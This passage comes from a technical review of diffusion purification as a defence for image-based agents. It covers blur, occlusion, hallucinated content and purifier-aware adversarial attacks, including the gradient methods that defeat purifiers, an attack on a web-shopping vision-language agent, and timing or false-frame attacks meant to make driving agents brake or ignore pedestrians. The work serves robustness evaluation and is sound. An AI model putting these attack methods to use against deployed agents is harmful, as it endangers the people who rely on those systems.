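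To handle larger edits, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on random rotations and shifts. In Pong, DMBP then scored 20 under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. Both scores are higher than those for the smaller edits without fine-tuning, but they report no score for the larger edits without fine-tuning and no result for Freeway. Fine-tuning also requires the defender to know which kind of edit to expect, and not needing to know this is one of the main advantages of purification.

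A diffusion model that receives tilted frames as further examples of clean ones learns that tilted frames are likely, so this training doesn't teach it to straighten them. To correct the tilt, it has to learn to produce the upright frame from the tilted one. Sun and colleagues don't specify which kind of training they used, though the high scores suggest that the policy received usable frames.

### Why colour is different

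DMBP's score of 20 under changed brightness seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues, who acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours. The difference is partly because Sun and colleagues convert every frame to grey, so their tests never involve colour, and partly because of what the model learns from its training images.

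Added noise can't hide a change that all the pixels share. Suppose an attack brightens a whole 84 × 84 frame by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the purifier adds noise of standard deviation 0.2. Averaged over all 7,056 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only $0.2/84 \approx 0.0024$, about 25 times smaller than the brightening. The brightening is therefore still detectable, and whether the model removes it depends on the distribution of clean images. Pong's background always has the same value, so a brighter one never occurs in clean frames and the model corrects it. Photographs vary in brightness and tint, so a slightly yellower photograph is still likely and the model leaves it unchanged.

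Street-camera images are closer to the photographs. If the purifier's training frames include both noon and dusk, it will probably leave a darkened street dark. This does no harm if the policy learned to drive in both, but the policy itself must then be robust to changes in lighting.

### How noise and blur erase small objects

Heavier damage calls for more added noise, and that puts the smallest objects at risk. Suppose an object covers $n$ pixels and differs from the background by $\Delta$. When a denoiser combines all its pixels in the best possible way, the object stands out from noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ by

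$$d = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. With $\Delta = 0.7$, a ball of four pixels and a paddle of sixteen compare as follows:

| Added noise $\sigma$ | Ball, 4 pixels | Paddle, 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The ball could be in any of about 7,000 places, so noise alone will usually produce a ball-like pattern of nearly four standard deviations in at least one of them. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the paddle's signal is still stronger than that, but the ball's is only 2.8 standard deviations. Since almost every clean Pong frame contains a ball, the purifier is likely to draw one in the wrong place. Earlier frames help by limiting where the ball could be. If they leave only 20 possible places, the strongest pattern produced by noise averages about 1.9 standard deviations, and the ball's signal will usually be stronger.

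Blur makes an object fainter by spreading it over more pixels. A ball of 2 × 2 pixels with the same contrast is 179 grey levels brighter than its background. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square reduces the peak difference to 79 levels, and an 11 × 11 square reduces it to 6. Under the noise that DiffPure adds to a photograph, about 42 grey levels, $d$ falls from 8.5 for the sharp ball to 4.7 after the light blur and 1.5 after the heavy one. The purifier can therefore recover a lightly blurred ball, but its noise almost completely hides a heavily blurred one.

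Fang and colleagues' restorer adds no noise, but it too does worst on blur. They trained it on seven kinds of damage and tested it on each separately across eight simulated control tasks, where the agent's average return on clean images is 769. The restorer brought the return to between 733 and 753 under rain, snow, haze, pixel noise, low light and image compression, but only to 569 under motion blur, compared with 557 without restoration.

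With out-of-focus blur, which was not in the restorer's training data, the agent averaged 536 points on restored images. The loss varied widely between tasks. A walking robot kept 927 of its 974 points, whereas a one-legged robot that has to stand upright kept 325 of 948. Frost, shadow, stronger colours and another type of pixel noise were also new to the restorer, but lowered the agent's average score by no more than 31 points.

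On the real robot arm, restoration handled motion blur much better. Fang and colleagues measured error as the difference between the joint movements the policy planned from recorded camera images and those of a human operator. The strongest blur raised this error by 134%, while the strongest rain, snow, haze, noise and compression changed it by at most 8%. The restorer removed 76% to 92% of the increase due to blur. It probably helped that the robot's frames are larger, at 168 × 224 pixels, and that the restorer had trained on recordings of the same tasks.

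Ordinary training weights every pixel equally, so an error in a small object adds little to the loss. Fang and colleagues therefore trained another version of the robot's restorer, weighting errors on the gripper and task objects five times as heavily as errors elsewhere. Under stronger blur, the arm placed a cup correctly in 19 of 20 attempts with this restorer and in none of 10 without it. The weighting improved the image quality of the task objects only modestly, so most of this gain probably comes from restoration in general.

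### When the content is gone

No calculation can recover an object that has left no trace in the frame. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, examine what diffusion models put in its place. The methods they study reconstruct a complete image $x$ from a damaged one, $y$, by following

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x).$$

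The first term favours likely images, and the second favours images that would look like $y$ after the damage. If a black box hides part of the picture, every possible filling produces the same $y$, so the second term doesn't help identify the correct one. The model therefore fills the box with whatever usually appears in such surroundings.

Jin and colleagues hid a square section, a quarter of the image, in each of 1,000 face photographs, and blurred the photographs in separate tests. In one blurred example, a standard method added part of a pair of glasses and details of the mouth that the blurred image did not support. At each step, their own method checks whether the change proposed by the diffusion model depends strongly on the exact starting point, and uses a more cautious version of that change. In the test with hidden squares, human judges who could see the original found the new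 method's result more faithful in 91% of the cases where a majority had a preference. A sampler can therefore add less unsupported detail, but a result judged more faithful than another can still be wrong.

The main danger for an agent is that the model will most likely fill a hidden area with something ordinary. Suppose something hides a pedestrian crossing, and 2% of the training frames with similar surroundings show a pedestrian there. A model that samples perfectly will draw a pedestrian in 2% of its fillings, whether or not someone is on the crossing. Even if DP-DQN's four candidates were independent, at least one would contain a pedestrian only 7.8% of the time. Averaging many fillings, as DMBP does, would leave a pedestrian so faint that the policy would probably ignore it.

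The methods that Jin and colleagues study are at least given the location of the damage, whereas a purifier such as DP-DQN's receives a frame with no indication of which parts are unreliable. If the patch in front of the ball happens to match Pong's background colour, the frame looks like an ordinary one without a ball. An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose, as a later section discusses.

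Image quality scores are a poor guide to whether a restoration is correct. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) compared images containing invented details with slightly blurred but correct ones, using industrial photographs and brain scans. Three standard scores, which compare pixels, structure and neural-network features, were all better for the images with invented details.

Kim and colleagues also built a diffusion method that deliberately creates false details, so that researchers can test ways of detecting them. One type of false detail is designed to agree with the damaged image. In the altered areas, the reconstruction with these details had an error of 0.003 against the damaged image, compared with 0.006 for an ordinary reconstruction, but an error of 0.041 against the true image, compared with 0.022. A restored image can therefore match the damaged one more closely and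 still be less accurate. The experiments don't measure how often restoration invents details by itself.

### Occlusion in robot tests

The most direct evidence on agents comes from restorers that are not diffusion models. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) tested a restoration network with two robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input, the large $\pi_{0.5}$ and the smaller SmolVLA. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks each policy completed, on the LIBERO-10 benchmark for $\pi_{0.5}$ and on Meta-World for SmolVLA.

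| Damage | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ with restorer | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with restorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 58 | 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 33 | 40.6 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 20 | 41.4 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 20.6 | 32.2 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 40 | 43.3 |
| Pixel noise | 87 | 79 | 27.6 | 34.6 |

Black lines covering half of the image almost completely disable $\pi_{0.5}$, but the restorer undoes nearly all of the harm. Each missing pixel has visible pixels close by, so any object wider than a line remains partly visible. Restoration therefore depends on how the missing pixels are arranged as well as how many there are.

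The black square is harder to explain in this way, because it covers the area where the robot usually handles objects. But the restorer had trained on successful recordings of the same tasks, with the same five types of damage, so it could learn what usually belongs behind the square. The unprotected $\pi_{0.5}$ also completed 65% of the tasks, so the hidden area was often not essential. The result shows that a restorer can fill in a familiar scene well enough for a robot to work in it, but it is little evidence of how a restorer would handle an unexpected object behind the square.

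Restoration can also lower success rates. With pixel noise, it reduced the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 87% to 79%, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues describe this as a recovery. It reduced SmolVLA's success rate on clean Meta-World images by 11 percentage points. On LIBERO-10, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 43% to 33% on clean images and from 16% to 11% on images with the black square. The researchers suggest that smaller policies are more sensitive to the slight changes that restoration introduces, and propose switching the restorer on only after detecting image damage.

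Fang and colleagues tested an opaque patch that their restorer had not been trained on. The agent's average return was 646, or 84% of its return on clean images. The loss again depended on the task. The agent lost 3% of its return when balancing a pole on a cart and 35% when turning an object with a simulated finger, where results also varied widely between runs.

### Objects missing from the training frames

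An object can be real, fully visible and still disappear if nothing like it was in the purifier's training data. In the earlier example, a clean pixel was always either 0.2 or 0.9. Suppose that a new object with a true value of 0.5 enters the scene, and that the denoiser receives exactly this value at $\sigma = 0.1$. The weights of the two known values are

$$w(0.2) = e^{-0.09/0.02} \approx 0.0111, \qquad w(0.9) = e^{-0.16/0.02} \approx 0.0003,$$

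and the average clean value is 0.22. The denoiser has turned the object into background without any attack, because it treats the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 as noise. A larger unfamiliar object might instead turn into the most similar familiar one, such as an overturned lorry into a stretch of pale road. Real networks only approximate this calculation and may leave the object partly intact, especially when there is little noise.

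Purification is less likely to remove an object that was rare in the training data than one that never appeared there. For a typical noise draw, the evidence from the frame multiplies the odds that an object is present by about $e^{d^2/2}$. An object that appears at a certain place in one training frame out of 1,000 needs a $d$ of about 3.7 to overcome its low prior probability, and one that appears in one frame out of a million needs only 5.3. An ideal model would therefore keep most rare objects that are large or clearly visible. No amount of evidence is enough for an object with a prior probability of zero. A trained network may also fail to learn an object that occurs only a few times in its data.

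This makes the choice of training frames part of the defence. Suppose the clean recordings come from a DQN that wins every Pong game 21 to 0. It never misses the ball, so the recordings contain no frames in which the ball has passed its paddle. Such frames are valid, but they lie outside the clean distribution that the purifier learns. An agent under attack makes more mistakes, so it is more likely to reach them. Recordings from weaker or more exploratory players would cover more of the valid frames.

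Adjusting the noise to each image could make matters worse. One of the classification methods described earlier adds more noise to images that the diffusion model scores as unusual. This is sensible if an attack made the image unusual, but an unfamiliar object can have the same effect, and the extra noise makes the object easier to erase.

The agent experiments in this section do not measure this risk. The researchers tested the purifiers and restorers on the same games or tasks they had trained on, and changed image quality without adding new objects that the agent needed to respond to. High scores under blur or missing lines are therefore no evidence that a purifier would preserve an animal on the road if its training frames contained only cars and people.

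### Learning a denoiser from damaged data

Collecting more varied recordings also brings in more damaged ones, which an ordinary diffusion model would learn to treat as normal. Liu and colleagues designed ADG (Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery) to train a denoiser on a mix of clean and damaged recordings without needing to know which are damaged.

ADG first adds noise to every sample up to a level $k_a$, at which clean and damaged samples are hard to tell apart. DiffPure uses the same effect to hide an attack. ADG then adds more noise, up to a higher level $k$, and trains a network to predict the sample at level $k_a$ instead of the clean original, which may not be available. The best prediction at level $k_a$ is a known combination of the noisier sample and the best estimate of the clean one, so the network still learns to estimate the noise correctly. Raising $k_a$ hides more of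 the damage but preserves less detail.

In the second stage, the network estimates how much noise each recorded sample contains, and ADG marks those with a large estimate as damaged. If the damage has scale $\iota$ and the network's own error has standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the strength of this signal relative to the background is

$$\mathrm{SNR}(k) = \frac{\iota^2\, \bar{\alpha}_k}{(1-\bar{\alpha}_k)\,\sigma_k^2}.$$

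If the network's error is the same at all levels, the signal is strongest at $k_a$, the lowest level the network was trained on, so ADG detects damage there. It then trains an ordinary DDPM on the samples it classifies as clean and uses this second model to repair the others. Both models work with short sequences, so the steps before and after a damaged one help to reconstruct it.

Deleting the damaged samples works less well than repairing them. Liu and colleagues compared several offline learning algorithms on simulated robots and found that deletion did not fully restore performance, particularly when there was little data, because it broke up the sequences. ADG's repairs brought performance close to that on clean data. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a related idea to recordings that an agent learns to imitate. Its diffusion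 model uses the connection between each state and the action taken in it, and a separate network estimates how many noise levels to remove.

ADG's experiments use lists of numbers, not images. Its second stage is also risky for a purifier that has to preserve unfamiliar objects, because a rare but genuine frame can look noisy to a network trained on few others like it. ADG might then mark the frame as damaged, leave it out of the second model's training data and replace it with something more common. Anyone using such a method on camera recordings would first have to check whether the frames it marks as damaged include the rare events that the agent most needs to recognise.

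## Attacks calculated through the purifier

Rain, blur and missing lines are the same whatever defence the agent uses, but an attacker can tailor changes to the purifier. Let $D(\tilde{s}, \xi)$ be the purified frame, where $\xi$ stands for all the purifier's random draws. An attack on the policy alone looks for the perturbed frame $\tilde{s}$ that minimises $Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$. The defended agent acts on $D(\tilde{s}, \xi)$ instead, so a purifier-aware attack minimises

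$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,Q(s, \pi(D(\tilde{s}, \xi)))\,\big].$$

A defence can do well against an attack calculated on the policy alone just because the attack didn't take the defence into account. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products, while an attacker alters the photo of a wrong one. When the agent compressed the page as a JPEG first, it chose correctly 40.0% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about the compression, but only 8.3% of the time against one who did. Attackers tend to find out about defences, and many purifiers use public diffusion models, so a serious test assumes that the attacker knows the defence.

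### How a failed attack can look like robustness

PGD and similar attacks need the gradient of the agent's or classifier's output with respect to the received image. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) gives three reasons this gradient is hard to calculate through a purifier. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers up to hundreds of times, and a gradient passed back through thousands of layers can vanish or explode. The usual calculation also stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Finally, each run uses new random draws, so the gradient differs between runs.

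If the gradient is wrong, the attack makes little progress and the classifier keeps giving the right answer, just as it would if the defence were robust. Researchers call this gradient masking and use several tools to avoid it.

To account for randomness, the evaluator runs the purifier several times on the same image, often 20, and follows the average gradient. This is usually called expectation over transformation (EOT).

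Approximate gradients save memory. The crudest method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real purifier but often calculates the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. The earlier example of a pixel whose clean value is 0.2 or 0.9 shows what can go wrong. For an ideal averaging denoiser, a small change in the received value $x$ changes the output by a factor of

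$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v \mid x)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(v \mid x)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the clean value $v$. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the factor is 0.08 for a received value of 0.84 and 3.1 for a value of 0.55, halfway between the two clean ones. BPDA assumes a factor of 1 for both. It therefore overrates pixels that the purifier restores and underrates pixels that it might get wrong.

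For DiffPure, Nie and colleagues used a better approximation, the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the reverse process. They described the results as full gradients, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the numerical solution makes them inexact. Attackers can also calculate the gradient through a simpler network that stands in for the purifier. When *Keep It Real* (2025) tried this with a U-Net, accuracy under attack was 69%, higher than without an attack, which is a clear sign that the attack failed.

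An attacker can calculate exact gradients with checkpointing, which stores only the image after each purification step and recalculates everything else one step at a time during the backward pass. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that checkpointing roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant. Without it, memory ran out beyond 150 steps of a related purifier.

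Even an attack calculated through the purifier can omit part of the gradient. Some purifiers clean an image by following a gradient of their own, and the attack has to include how that gradient changes with the input. *TARO* (2026) describes how the purifier CLIPure appeared robust because an evaluation had left this part out.

Random defences are also hard to evaluate. Suppose a classifier gets an image right in 99% of purification runs. If the evaluator checks the image after each of 100 attack steps and counts any mistake as a successful attack, the image has a 63% chance of failing even if the attack does nothing. *Keep It Real* estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a nine-step purifier, using 64 images and two data-centre graphics cards for two days. It also warns that the purifier's variability can cause mistakes on images that the classifier otherwise gets right. Du and colleagues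 avoid the problem by saving the attacked images and averaging the classifier's output over 50 new purification runs.

### How DiffPure's scores fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure in 2022 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, using adjoint gradients averaged over 20 draws. On 512 CIFAR-10 images with an attack budget of 8/255, accuracy was 70.64%. The best comparable classifier trained on attacked images, without extra data, reached 65.24%. When the attack used BPDA with averaging instead, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40%, an early sign of how much the result depended on the way the gradient was calculated.

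DiffAttack, the method of Kang and colleagues, recalculates the purification in segments to save memory. It also adds the goal of pushing each image in the reverse process away from the image at the same noise level in the forward process, which gives the attack a useful signal at intermediate steps instead of only at the end. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy in this and other evaluations, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table's figure for Lee and Kim comes from Liu and Wei.

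| Evaluation | Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% | 40.9% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | DiffAttack | 46.9% | 28.1% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, full gradients | 46.8% | – |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD, exact gradients | 41.8% | 22% |

The fall from 70.6% to about 47% is far too large to be due to chance, but the change since 2023 is less certain. Du and colleagues used 510 CIFAR-10 images but only 100 ImageNet images, so their ImageNet result has a standard error of about four points. With another ImageNet classifier, WideResNet-50-2, they measured 34%, slightly above Kang and colleagues' 31.25%.

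When Du and colleagues re-scored DiffAttack's images with their own averaging procedure, accuracy rose from the published 46.9% to 61.6%. In the same comparison, an attack with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 42.8%. DiffAttack's published figure was therefore close to later estimates partly because a lenient way of counting successful attacks compensated for a weaker attack.

Du and colleagues compared attacks using BPDA and exact gradients, keeping everything else the same. With 20 draws per attack step, the DiffPure purifier's accuracy was 86.1% under BPDA and 41.8% under exact gradients. For a second purifier based on DDPM, the figures were 76.5% and 35.5%.

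With these revisions, DiffPure scores well below classifiers trained on attacked images, at least under the type of attack used in their training. Such training doesn't carry over well to other attacks. In a comparison by Nie and colleagues, a classifier trained against per-pixel changes scored 49.0% under them but only 4.8% when the attack shifted pixels sideways. DiffPure scored 55.0% under that second attack, although this figure also comes from the 2022 tests and may be too high.

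### Randomness and compression

When Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. They suspected that the randomness was protecting the classifier, which would help explain why the early attacks failed so badly.

Liu and Wei fixed the purifier's random draws and used the same ones for the attack and the test, so the attacker faced a deterministic function. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the accuracy of a DDPM purifier under PGD fell from 71.9% with fresh draws to 23.7% with fixed ones. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5% under BPDA. They also cite another group that controlled the randomness and found an accuracy of only 16.8% on CIFAR-10.

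Averaging gradients recovered only part of this difference. With fresh draws, averaging lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.9% to 59.3%. The averaged attack is the best one against the purifier's average behaviour, but the test uses a single run, which can differ considerably from that average. Liu and Wei found that the direction of the averaged attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the direction of the attack calculated for the draws used in the test. For an attack calculated with a different set of draws, the correlation was 0.08.

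What remains with fixed draws comes from the compression of small changes described earlier. Going through more noise levels strengthens it, and the classifier is then right more often:

| Noise levels | Noise added, then reverse process | Reverse process only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 23.7% | 34.9% |
| 150 | 35.3% | 43.0% |

This relationship is regular enough to predict robustness without calculating a gradient through the purifier. Liu and Wei measured how much the purifier compresses random changes and how large a change the classifier can withstand by itself. For 100 noise levels, they used these measurements to predict robustness of 26.0% for the full procedure and 40.9% for the reverse process alone, both somewhat above the measured values.

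Liu and Wei count only the accuracy with fixed draws as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. That may be too strict for a working system. An attacker usually can't know the next random draws, so the randomness hinders attacks as long as it stays unpredictable. It is hard to say how much, because a more thorough attack can average over more draws. If a defender averages many runs to get steadier answers, the system also becomes more predictable to the attacker. *PurSAMERE* (2026) avoids the question with a deterministic purifier, which it tests against an attacker who knows even the random seed. However, the test still uses approximate gradients, which remain a source of doubt.

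### Purifiers in front of a web-shopping agent

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues published web-shop tests that apply purifier-aware evaluation to a recent agent. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. It isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, and each test is a single decision. The attacker can change each pixel of one product photo by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The table shows how often the agent chose correctly on 60 attacked pages, and how much each defence reduced its accuracy on clean pages.

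| Defence | Cost on clean pages | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the parts of the page that most strongly activate the agent's vision network. In the last row, it also adds more noise to the rest of the page.

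Diffusion purifiers do better than JPEG compression, but two of them lose around 30 points once the attacker calculates through them. Lin and colleagues call the figures in the last column upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them. Their attack used 60 steps and averaged over only two noise draws per step, whereas Du and colleagues used 100 steps and 20 draws in their CIFAR-10 tests. The 80.8% in the last row could therefore reflect a stronger defence, an attack too weak for the extra noise, or both.

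They recommend that future evaluations include two checks. The first is to run the attack for longer (they used 180 steps) to see whether accuracy is still falling. The second is to raise the pixel budget. A larger budget includes every change a smaller one allows, so if accuracy rises, the attack is not finding the most damaging changes.

### What the tests of DP-DQN and DMBP covered

Sun and Zheng define robustness against an attacker who knows the agent's policy and responds to it as well as possible. Their algorithm for small environments follows this definition, because its attacker takes the agent's worst-case choice into account. DP-DQN, the version for images, does not follow it. During training, PGD targets the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value on the perturbed frame itself, and the purifier runs only afterwards. The attack is therefore calculated without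 considering the purifier, the four candidates or the worst-case choice among them.

The paper describes the test attacks by their goals and doesn't say that any of them was calculated through the purifier. PGD had the same stated goal and number of steps as in training, so the test attack probably also targeted the Q-network alone. PA-AD is harder to judge because part of it learns from rewards. If that part learned while the purifier was running, it could have learned which wrong actions it could cause, even without a gradient through the purifier. The paper doesn't say which agent PA-AD trained against.

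DP-DQN's scores are also inconclusive. They hardly change between budgets of 1/255 and 15/255, which could mean that the purifier removes nearly all of the perturbation or that the attacks never got past it. Raising the budget further would help distinguish these explanations. With no limit, an attacker could replace the frame with a different valid one, so an effective attack must succeed once the budget is large enough.

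A Pong purifier might withstand attacks better than DiffPure because the ball has high contrast. But a purifier-aware attack targets the trained network, including its errors on inputs unlike its training data.

If the ordinary DP-DQN purifier compressed changes as the CIFAR-10 purifier does, about 30% of a 15/255 attack, or 4.5 grey levels, would remain after its 30 reverse steps. In the 2021 tests described at the start, PA-AD reduced an unprotected Pong DQN to −21 with a budget of a twentieth of a grey level. A remainder almost 90 times larger would be more than enough if it pushed the network in a harmful direction. Yet an ordinary DQN behind this purifier scored 18.8 under PA-AD. Either the Pong purifier compresses changes much more strongly, or the remainder no longer pointed in a harmful direction. In the second case, a purifier-aware attack would be designed to correct the direction.

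DMBP's tests on simulated robots took the purifier into account, but they searched only 20 random changes. For a robot described by 11 numbers, the best of 20 random directions has a correlation of about 0.5 with the most harmful one. For an 84 × 84 frame, the correlation would be about 0.02, so this kind of search provides almost no evidence about images. The later Pong test of DMBP used PGD, but only at 1/255, which is too small a limit to show whether DMBP protects image-based agents.

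The pixel-attack scores show that purification protects an agent against an attacker who has the policy but doesn't calculate the attack through the purifier. This is useful, for example, against perturbations prepared for a publicly available policy. The scores don't show that the agent can withstand an attacker who knows the whole system, and purification's record in image classification is a good reason not to assume it can.

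A stronger test is feasible. Kang and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation on CIFAR-10 that calculated gradients directly through 14 diffusion steps without any memory-saving technique. DP-DQN's purifiers take at most 30 steps, which checkpointing can handle easily. The test would have to include all four candidates and the worst-case choice, and average over enough random draws. Sun and Zheng have published their code, so other researchers could run this test.

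### What is different for an agent

Classification tests weight every image equally and end after one answer, but an agent's mistakes differ in importance and each action affects which frames come next. When the rotated frames in Freeway led DP-DQN to choose wrong actions, for example, many of those actions lost no points. An evaluation should therefore measure the return over whole games as well as the share of wrong actions.

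Making new random draws for each frame makes any one attack attempt less reliable, but it also gives the attacker another chance. Whether this helps or hurts the agent depends on how many wrong actions it takes to cause harm. If an attack causes a wrong action in 50% of attempts, independently each time, and the agent fails only after ten wrong actions in a row, a given series of ten attempts succeeds about once in 1,000 times. But if a single wrong action is fatal, such as driving onto an occupied crossing, an attack that works only 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in four seconds, because an agent making 15 decisions a second gives the attacker 60 attempts.

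Errors can also compound. If a wrong action leads to a situation missing from the purifier's training frames, the purifier is more likely to make mistakes, which makes the next attack easier.

An attacker can also choose when to act, for example by attacking in Pong only when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Reinforcement learning can find such a strategy with or without a purifier, because a fixed purifier can be treated as part of the policy under attack. If the purifier is history-conditioned, the attacker's state must also include the purifier's memory. Sun and Zheng called attacks that manipulate an agent's beliefs over time an open problem.

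An attacker can also exploit DP-DQN's caution to make the agent wait for no reason. This may only require putting a false car in one of the four candidates, whereas making a dangerous action look safe generally requires misleading the agent in all four. Needless waiting does little damage in a game where it loses a few points, but a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway can cause an accident.

Speed currently limits such attacks outside simulations. A gradient calculation typically takes about three times as long as running the network, so ten PGD steps on the same graphics card would take roughly 0.3 seconds per frame through DP-DQN-F and about 4.6 seconds through DP-DQN-O. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second allows only 0.07 seconds for each. This delay is a weak safeguard, because an attacker may have faster hardware or prepare a perturbation in advance for a predictable situation.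 A real agent also needs a faster purifier, which would reduce the time needed to compute an attack.

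## Why a realistic false frame passes through unchanged

A realistic false frame gets past even a perfect purifier. If the attacker replaces the true Pong frame with another that the game could have produced, for example one with the ball higher up, the purifier has nothing to correct, because it learned to produce frames like this one. Better training would not stop this attack, though it might remove many of the network errors that purifier-aware attacks exploit.

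### What a perfect purifier calculates

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, worked out what a perfectly trained reverse process returns when it starts from a received frame $\tilde{s}$ at noise level $\sigma$. The probability of ending at a particular clean frame $s$ is

$$p(s \mid \tilde{s}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{clean}}(s) \times \mathcal{N}(\tilde{s};\, s,\, \sigma^2 \mathbf{I}).$$

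The first factor is how common $s$ is in unattacked play. The second is a bell curve that peaks when $s$ equals the received frame and falls as the distance between them grows.

The earlier one-pixel examples used this formula with two equally common clean values, 0.2 for background and 0.9 for ball. There the attacked value was 0.84, which no clean frame contains. Suppose the attacker instead sends 0.2 when the true value is 0.9. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the weights are

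$$w(0.2) = e^{0} = 1, \qquad w(0.9) = e^{-0.49/0.08} = e^{-6.125} \approx 0.0022,$$

and the average clean value is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.0022}{1 + 0.0022} \approx 0.20.$$

The ball is gone, and a purifier that samples would restore it in only about one run out of 460. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that a single-step denoiser returns approximately this average, with an error that shrinks as the network's training loss does. Better training therefore moves the output closer to 0.20, which is the wrong answer.

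The false value has the highest possible closeness factor because its distance from the received value is zero, so the true value can be more probable only if it is much more common. A result of Xiao and colleagues implies that a purifier that returns the single most probable frame will return the true frame only if it is at least $e^{d^2/2\sigma^2}$ times as common as the false one, where $d$ is the distance between the two. In the example, that factor is about 457.

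The first factor often favours the false frame as well. If 2% of clean frames of a crossing show a pedestrian, an empty crossing is 49 times as common, so both factors favour a false frame with the pedestrian removed. The purifier might replace a very rare false frame with a more common one, but it would do the same to a true frame with that rare content.

Adding more noise weakens the closeness factor without recovering the truth. At $\sigma = 1$, the purifier would draw the ball in 44% of runs whether the pixel was really ball or background, because its input is 0.2 in both cases. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) illustrates that even on ordinary attacked images, raising DiffPure's noise level from $\tau^* = 0.2$ to 0.4 can change the content instead of restoring it.

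Running the purifier several times doesn't help much either. At $\sigma = 0.2$, even if the runs were independent, at least one of DP-DQN's four candidates would contain the ball in only 0.9% of frames. DensePure purifies an image many times and takes a majority vote among the classifier's answers. This corrects occasional sampling errors, but with a false frame it would make the wrong answer more certain. Xiao and colleagues consider it reasonable to favour images close to the received one because attackers usually have a limited budget, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a false frame that exceeds the budget.

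Purification leaves the false content of a realistic frame unchanged, and the policy acts on that content. Individual pixels may still change, since *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers alter even clean images.

### Pixel distance does not measure importance

The pixel attacks that purifiers remove can be larger than the false frames that they leave alone. The Euclidean size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On an 84 × 84 frame scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 15/255 has size

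$$\sqrt{7056} \times \tfrac{15}{255} = 84 \times 0.0588 \approx 4.94.$$

If a ball covers 2 × 2 pixels and is 0.6 brighter than its background, moving it to a new place darkens four pixels and brightens four others by 0.6 each. This change has size $\sqrt{8 \times 0.6^2} \approx 1.70$. The table compares it with other changes.

| Change to the frame | Euclidean size | Largest change to one pixel |
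|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 1/255 | 0.33 | 1 grey level |
| Every pixel by 15/255 | 4.94 | 15 grey levels |
| Ball removed | 1.20 | 153 grey levels |
| Ball moved sideways by one pixel | 1.20 | 153 grey levels |
| Ball moved anywhere it doesn't overlap its old place | 1.70 | 153 grey levels |
| 30 pixels of the score display changed by 0.6 | 3.29 | 153 grey levels |

Neither the Euclidean size of a change nor the per-pixel limit reflects how much the change matters in the game. Moving the ball by one pixel has the same Euclidean size as removing it, and moving it across the whole screen is no larger than moving it two pixels. Changing the score display is larger than any of these, although it doesn't affect where the paddle should go. A per-pixel limit of 15/255 rules out moving the ball, which exceeds it about tenfold, but it also rules out changing the score display.

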